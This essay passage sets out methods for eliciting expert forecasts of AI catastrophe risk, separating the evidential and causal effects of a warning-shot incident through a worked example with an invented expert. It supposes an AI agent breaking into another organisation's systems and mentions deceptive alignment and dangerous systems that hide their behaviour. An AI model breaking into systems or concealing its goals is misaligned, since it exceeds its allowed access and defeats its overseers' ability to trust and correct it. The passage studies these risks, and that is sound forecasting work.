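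The table below lists questions that elicit the evidential and causal effects separately, with answers from Leila, an invented expert. The event is again an AI agent that breaks into another organisation's systems by 2030.

| Part | Question | Leila's answer |
|---|---|---|
| P(hard) | Of 100 worlds that fit everything you know, in how many is alignment hard? | 40 |
| P(W given hard) | Of 100 worlds where it is hard, in how many does the event happen? | 50 |
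| P(W given easy) | Of 100 worlds where it is easy, in how many does the event happen? | 25 |
| P(R given W) | If the event happens, how often do at least two major governments pass a binding limit on training within two years? | 60% |
| P(R given no W) | If it doesn't happen, how often do they pass one anyway? | 10% |
| P(C given hard, no R) | What is the risk of catastrophe if alignment is hard and they pass no limit? | 35% |
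| P(C given easy, no R) | What is the risk if alignment is easy and they pass no limit? | 3.5% |
| P(C given R) | By how much would the limit cut each of these risks? | By half |

The last row needs one fewer question because it assumes that the limit reduces both risks in the same proportion. An expert who shares Carlsmith's doubts and thinks a response helps least when alignment is hard should give the two figures separately.

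The question about the response needs more detail than the table has room for, because governments don't react to every break-in alike. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an event has to come early enough for people to act on it and has to make an impression. It also helps if the event is sudden, because people may not notice a danger they have gradually become used to. A researcher could therefore add that the break-in happens over a few days, leads the news and disrupts hospitals. These details would make the event less likely but the answer about governments more reliable.

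Breaking the estimate into parts isolates each factor in the model, so in principle it gives both effects, but it misses any factor the model leaves out. If Leila thinks a break-in could also teach criminals a new method, her answers in the table will understate the danger. People also find some of the questions strange. Few experts will have considered how often agents would misbehave in worlds where alignment turns out to be easy, even though how much they should learn from an incident depends on the answer.

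### Checking an expert's direct answer

Before showing Leila the table, the researcher asks her directly what probability she would give to catastrophe if she learned that the break-in had happened. She says 21%.

Her component estimates give a different figure. Alignment is hard in 40 of every 100 worlds, and the event happens in half of those, or 20. Alignment is easy in the other 60, and the event happens in a quarter of those, or 15. Learning of the event therefore raises her probability that alignment is hard from 40% to 20/35, or 57%. If governments passed no limit, the risk would be 0.57 × 35% + 0.43 × 3.5% = 21.5%. But she thinks there is a 60% chance that they will pass one, and she expects it to halve the risk. On average this multiplies the risk by 0.7, which brings it to 15%.

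Her direct answer of 21% is six points higher than that and only half a point below the 21.5% she would get with no response. She probably thought about what the break-in revealed and forgot what governments would do. Her separate estimates would give 21% only if she believed that a strong response follows fewer than one break-in in twenty.

The parts also show what she would probably have said if she had made a different mistake or read the question differently.

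| Direct answer | What would explain it |
|---|---|
| 21.5% | She learned from the event but left out the response |
| 16.1% | She left out both the evidence and the response |
| 15.05% | She included both, as the question intended |
| 11.3% | She read it as asking what causing the event would do |
| 10.75% | She took a strong response for granted |
| 10.5% | She counted the response twice |

An answer near 21% matches only one row, but the values in the bottom three rows are too close to tell apart. If Leila had said 11%, the researcher would have had to ask how she reached that estimate.

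As with the misread survey prompt, a consistency check wouldn't have caught her mistake. A 35% chance of the event multiplied by 21% is 7.4%, which is consistent with the 13.4% overall estimate that her individual probabilities imply.

The researcher should show Leila both the direct answer and the computed one, rather than replace the first with the second, and ask which she wants to change. Leila may say that she had forgotten about governments and now prefers 15%. She may decide that 60% was too hopeful. Or she may say that 21% is right because the break-in would damage the organisations that could prevent a catastrophe, in which case the model needs another arrow.

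Once the parts are settled, the remaining figures can be calculated from them. If nothing changes, Leila should put the risk at 15% after learning of a break-in and 12.5% after learning there was none. Causing a break-in would give a risk of 11.3%, and preventing one would give 15.3%. The causal effect is therefore −4.0 points, and the evidential effect, averaged over all worlds, is about +6.5. A reader given only her two conditional estimates would learn only that a warning shot is associated with a risk 2.5 points higher.

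### Asking how often a warning shot would change the outcome

Some forecasters have tried to estimate the causal effect in one step. An essay by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), prompted one such attempt. Soares doubted that governments would respond adequately to a warning about AI, since COVID had been a warning about pandemics and the world's response to it fell short. He also considered the objection that a government's response might depend on how senior its sensible advisers are.

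A commenter under the essay posted a quick forecast, with a warning that the numbers were very rough. The question was how likely it is that one or more warning shots would make the difference between doom and a flourishing future, given that doom would be the default without them. The commenter multiplied four probabilities:

- 75% that at least one warning shot happens
- 50% that people working on alignment, and the effective altruism community, have a good plan for reacting to it
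- 35% that they have enough influence to get the plan carried out
- 5% that the plan then tips the outcome from doom to a flourishing future

The product is about 0.66%. If we take the warning shot as given, the other three factors multiply to just under 0.9%. The worked example is far more optimistic, with a warning shot preventing 21% of the catastrophes that would otherwise have happened in the worlds where it occurs.

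This design isolates the causal effect because respondents start from worlds where catastrophe is already on the way, then estimate what a warning shot would change. The commenter also noted that a warning shot can be useful without accurately representing the alignment community's biggest fears, as long as it frightens people and a plan is ready.

The 0.66% figure is a share of the worlds that would otherwise end in catastrophe, so the absolute reduction in risk is 0.66% times the default risk. With the worked example's default risk of 20.9%, that is about 0.14 percentage points.

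The forecast also counts only the benefit from one community's plan and leaves out laws that governments would pass on their own. It has no term for a warning shot that makes matters worse, so the answer can't be negative. The 75% should be the chance of a warning shot in worlds heading for catastrophe, which may differ from the chance in general. In the worked example, warning shots happen in 40% of all worlds but in 56% of the worlds where catastrophe would follow without one, because more of those are hard worlds. If dangerous systems are good at hiding, warning shots would instead be less common in those worlds than in general.

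Forecasts about what would have happened otherwise also can't be checked. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who posts as elifland, encountered this problem in a debate about whether society would solve deceptive alignment (AI systems that only appear to share their developers' goals) without help from people worried about existential risk. He objected to a prediction market because it concerned what would actually happen, not what would happen if those people did nothing.

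He got around the problem by forecasting someone's later judgement. He gave a 60% chance that in January 2030 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would credit people motivated by existential risk with at least half of the reduction in risk from deceptive alignment. In his example, the risk is 5% but would have been 9% if nobody had worked on deceptive alignment. Hubinger would have to believe that it would have been above 7% without them.

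We could do the same for a real incident: "In January 2030, will a named panel judge that the chance of catastrophe would be at least a tenth higher if the July 2026 attack had never happened?" The panel's judgment would settle the question on a stated date, so a market or a tournament could use it. But forecasters would be predicting the panel's opinion, and the panel would have as much trouble as anyone else separating the effects. It would help if the panel also had to estimate how likely governments would have been to act without the attack.

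### Risk with and without named safeguards

The remaining design leaves out the warning shot and asks about the effect of a particular response. A sample wording is: "Suppose AI systems can do X. What is the yearly risk of catastrophe if developers and governments have put safeguards A and B in place, and what is it if they haven't?"

The Forecasting Research Institute asked questions of this kind in its 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk. Experts estimated the annual risk of an epidemic that humans cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to 0.4% if, in addition, developers had protected their models against misuse and governments required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

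Most of the danger in these answers comes from the ability, and the safeguards remove 1.1 of the 1.5 points. The experts had to suppose that the ability existed before they considered the safeguards, so the answers compare two worlds with equally capable AI. This improves on the earlier survey question about regulation, but a world with both safeguards may still be better governed in other ways. Survey designers could address this by stating that a coin toss decided whether the safeguards came into force.

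The design estimates the effect of the response but not how likely anyone is to adopt it, so to get the causal effect of a warning shot we would need to ask about adoption separately. If an incident raised the chance that both safeguards are in place from 20% to 60%, the yearly risk with capable models would fall from about 1.3% to about 0.8%. If the incident didn't change what governments did, the safeguards would still reduce risk just as much when adopted, but the incident would have no causal effect through them.

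The Forecasting Research Institute told Will Aldred that it was very interested in studying which kinds of worrying AI behaviour would lead policymakers to respond in different ways. Combining the answers with estimates of what each response would achieve would give a much better idea of the value of a warning shot.

### Entering the answers in a risk model

A risk model should store the component probabilities behind each final estimate, along with the definitions of the event and the response and the date of the forecast, because experts with similar estimates can disagree about causal effects. For example, two hypothetical experts, Leila and Tomas, agree about the chance that alignment is hard and about the risks. Tomas thinks a break-in is equally likely (35%) whether alignment is hard or easy, and that it wouldn't change the 10% chance of a strong response. After a break-in, his estimate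 is 15.3% and Leila's is 15%. But Leila thinks that causing a break-in would lower the risk by four percentage points, while Tomas thinks it would have no effect.

When we combine experts' estimates in the model, it is usually better to average each part than to average their final answers. Averaging Leila's and Tomas's parts gives an estimate of 15.5% after a break-in and a causal effect of −2 points. The model can also give estimates that neither was asked for directly, such as 9.4% if governments pass a limit.

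Averaging the parts can mislead when experts fall into opposing camps. Suppose half of them think dangerous systems are clumsy and three times as likely as safe ones to cause an incident, and the other half think they are discreet and a third as likely. The average is a likelihood ratio of about one, which would mean that an incident is no evidence either way, and no expert believes that. The model should then keep two sets of parts and report both results.

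Once people have seen the response, the modeller should replace its probability with what happened. In Leila's model, a binding limit raises the probability from 60% to 100%, and the estimate after a break-in becomes 10.75%, not half of 15%. If the response is hard to classify, as it was in the autumn of 2026, the modeller can enter the probability that it will turn out to have been strong.

Every number in the model also needs a label for how the expert interpreted the question. She might have estimated the risk of catastrophe on learning that the event had happened, the risk if someone caused the event, or the risk with a particular response already in place. Many published figures would have to be labelled "unclear". A modeller could cautiously enter the adversarial collaboration's figures as P(C|W).

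Storing the parts lets researchers check some of them. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it, but by the end of 2030 we will know whether the break-in happened, and two years later whether governments passed a limit. McCaslin and colleagues suggest returning to their participants as the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether their estimates change as they predicted. If a break-in happens, a researcher with the parts on record could check more specifically whether Leila's probability that alignment is hard has risen from 40% to about 57%. If her probability hasn't risen that way, her original likelihoods didn't describe how she actually learns.

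### Whether the extra questions are worth the trouble

Nine questions take more effort to answer than one, which is a concern. The experts in the conditional-trees study were willing to be interviewed but much less willing to rate questions afterwards. The researchers gave the sixteen-combination survey only to the superforecasters because it was so laborious to complete. Even the superforecasters often began with conditional estimates that contradicted their overall ones. McCaslin and colleagues add that there is little experimental evidence about the best way to elicit conditional forecasts, so nobody knows how accurate the answers to more elaborate questions would be.

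Errors in the parts could also add up when the parts are combined, but in Leila's case fairly large errors have a limited effect. If she had put the chance that alignment is hard at 50% instead of 40%, her estimate after a break-in would rise from 15% to about 17%. If she had thought a strong response 50% likely instead of 60%, it would rise to about 16%. By comparison, forgetting the response changed it by six points. Averaging across a panel also tends to cancel random errors, but not an omission that many people share.

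Thinking through the details may itself change people's beliefs. When the seven superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction for all sixteen combinations, their average overall estimate was 0.94%, compared with 0.25% for the group in the main survey several months earlier. Two people accounted for the rise, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers couldn't say whether events in the meantime or the exercise itself had changed their minds. Vivid scenarios might have made extinction feel more likely than it is, or reminded the two of dangers they had left out.

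A short version would reduce the burden by asking only how likely a strong response is after the event, and how high the risk would be with and without that response. This requires three answers instead of one, but it is enough to keep an expert from forgetting the response. A researcher who also wants the causal effect can ask for the remaining cells of the grid. She can also ask people who study governments about the response, and people who train AI systems about how often agents would misbehave. Leila, for example, was probably less qualified to give her 60% than any of her other answers.

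The words "hard" and "easy" are a more serious problem. Two experts may both give "hard" a 40% chance when one means that today's methods would fail without major improvements and the other means that no method would ever work. Averaging their answers would then be pointless.

Researchers could define terms such as "hard" by an observable result. One question from the conditional-trees interviews depends on a 2030 survey of the leaders of safety teams at four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Respondents would estimate how likely human extinction would be within twenty years if somebody trained a highly capable AI with the methods of the day. The question resolves yes if their median answer is above 50%, though the expert who proposed it had suggested a threshold of 95%. If researchers used that survey to define "hard", every expert would be forecasting the same thing.

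This definition is flawed because a frightening incident in 2029 would probably raise the safety leaders' estimates even if alignment were no harder than before. The survey result would then be partly an effect of the warning shot, but the model requires a cause of it. Asking a panel to judge the question long afterwards, once people know more about how the systems worked, would reduce the problem, but the answer would come too late for most decisions.

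Leila can check her own reasoning without a shared definition of "hard", as long as she means the same thing by it in every row of the table. Experts need a shared definition only if their answers will be pooled. Researchers who can't agree on one can use the grid of events and responses instead, since a law and a break-in are both much easier to define than the difficulty of alignment.
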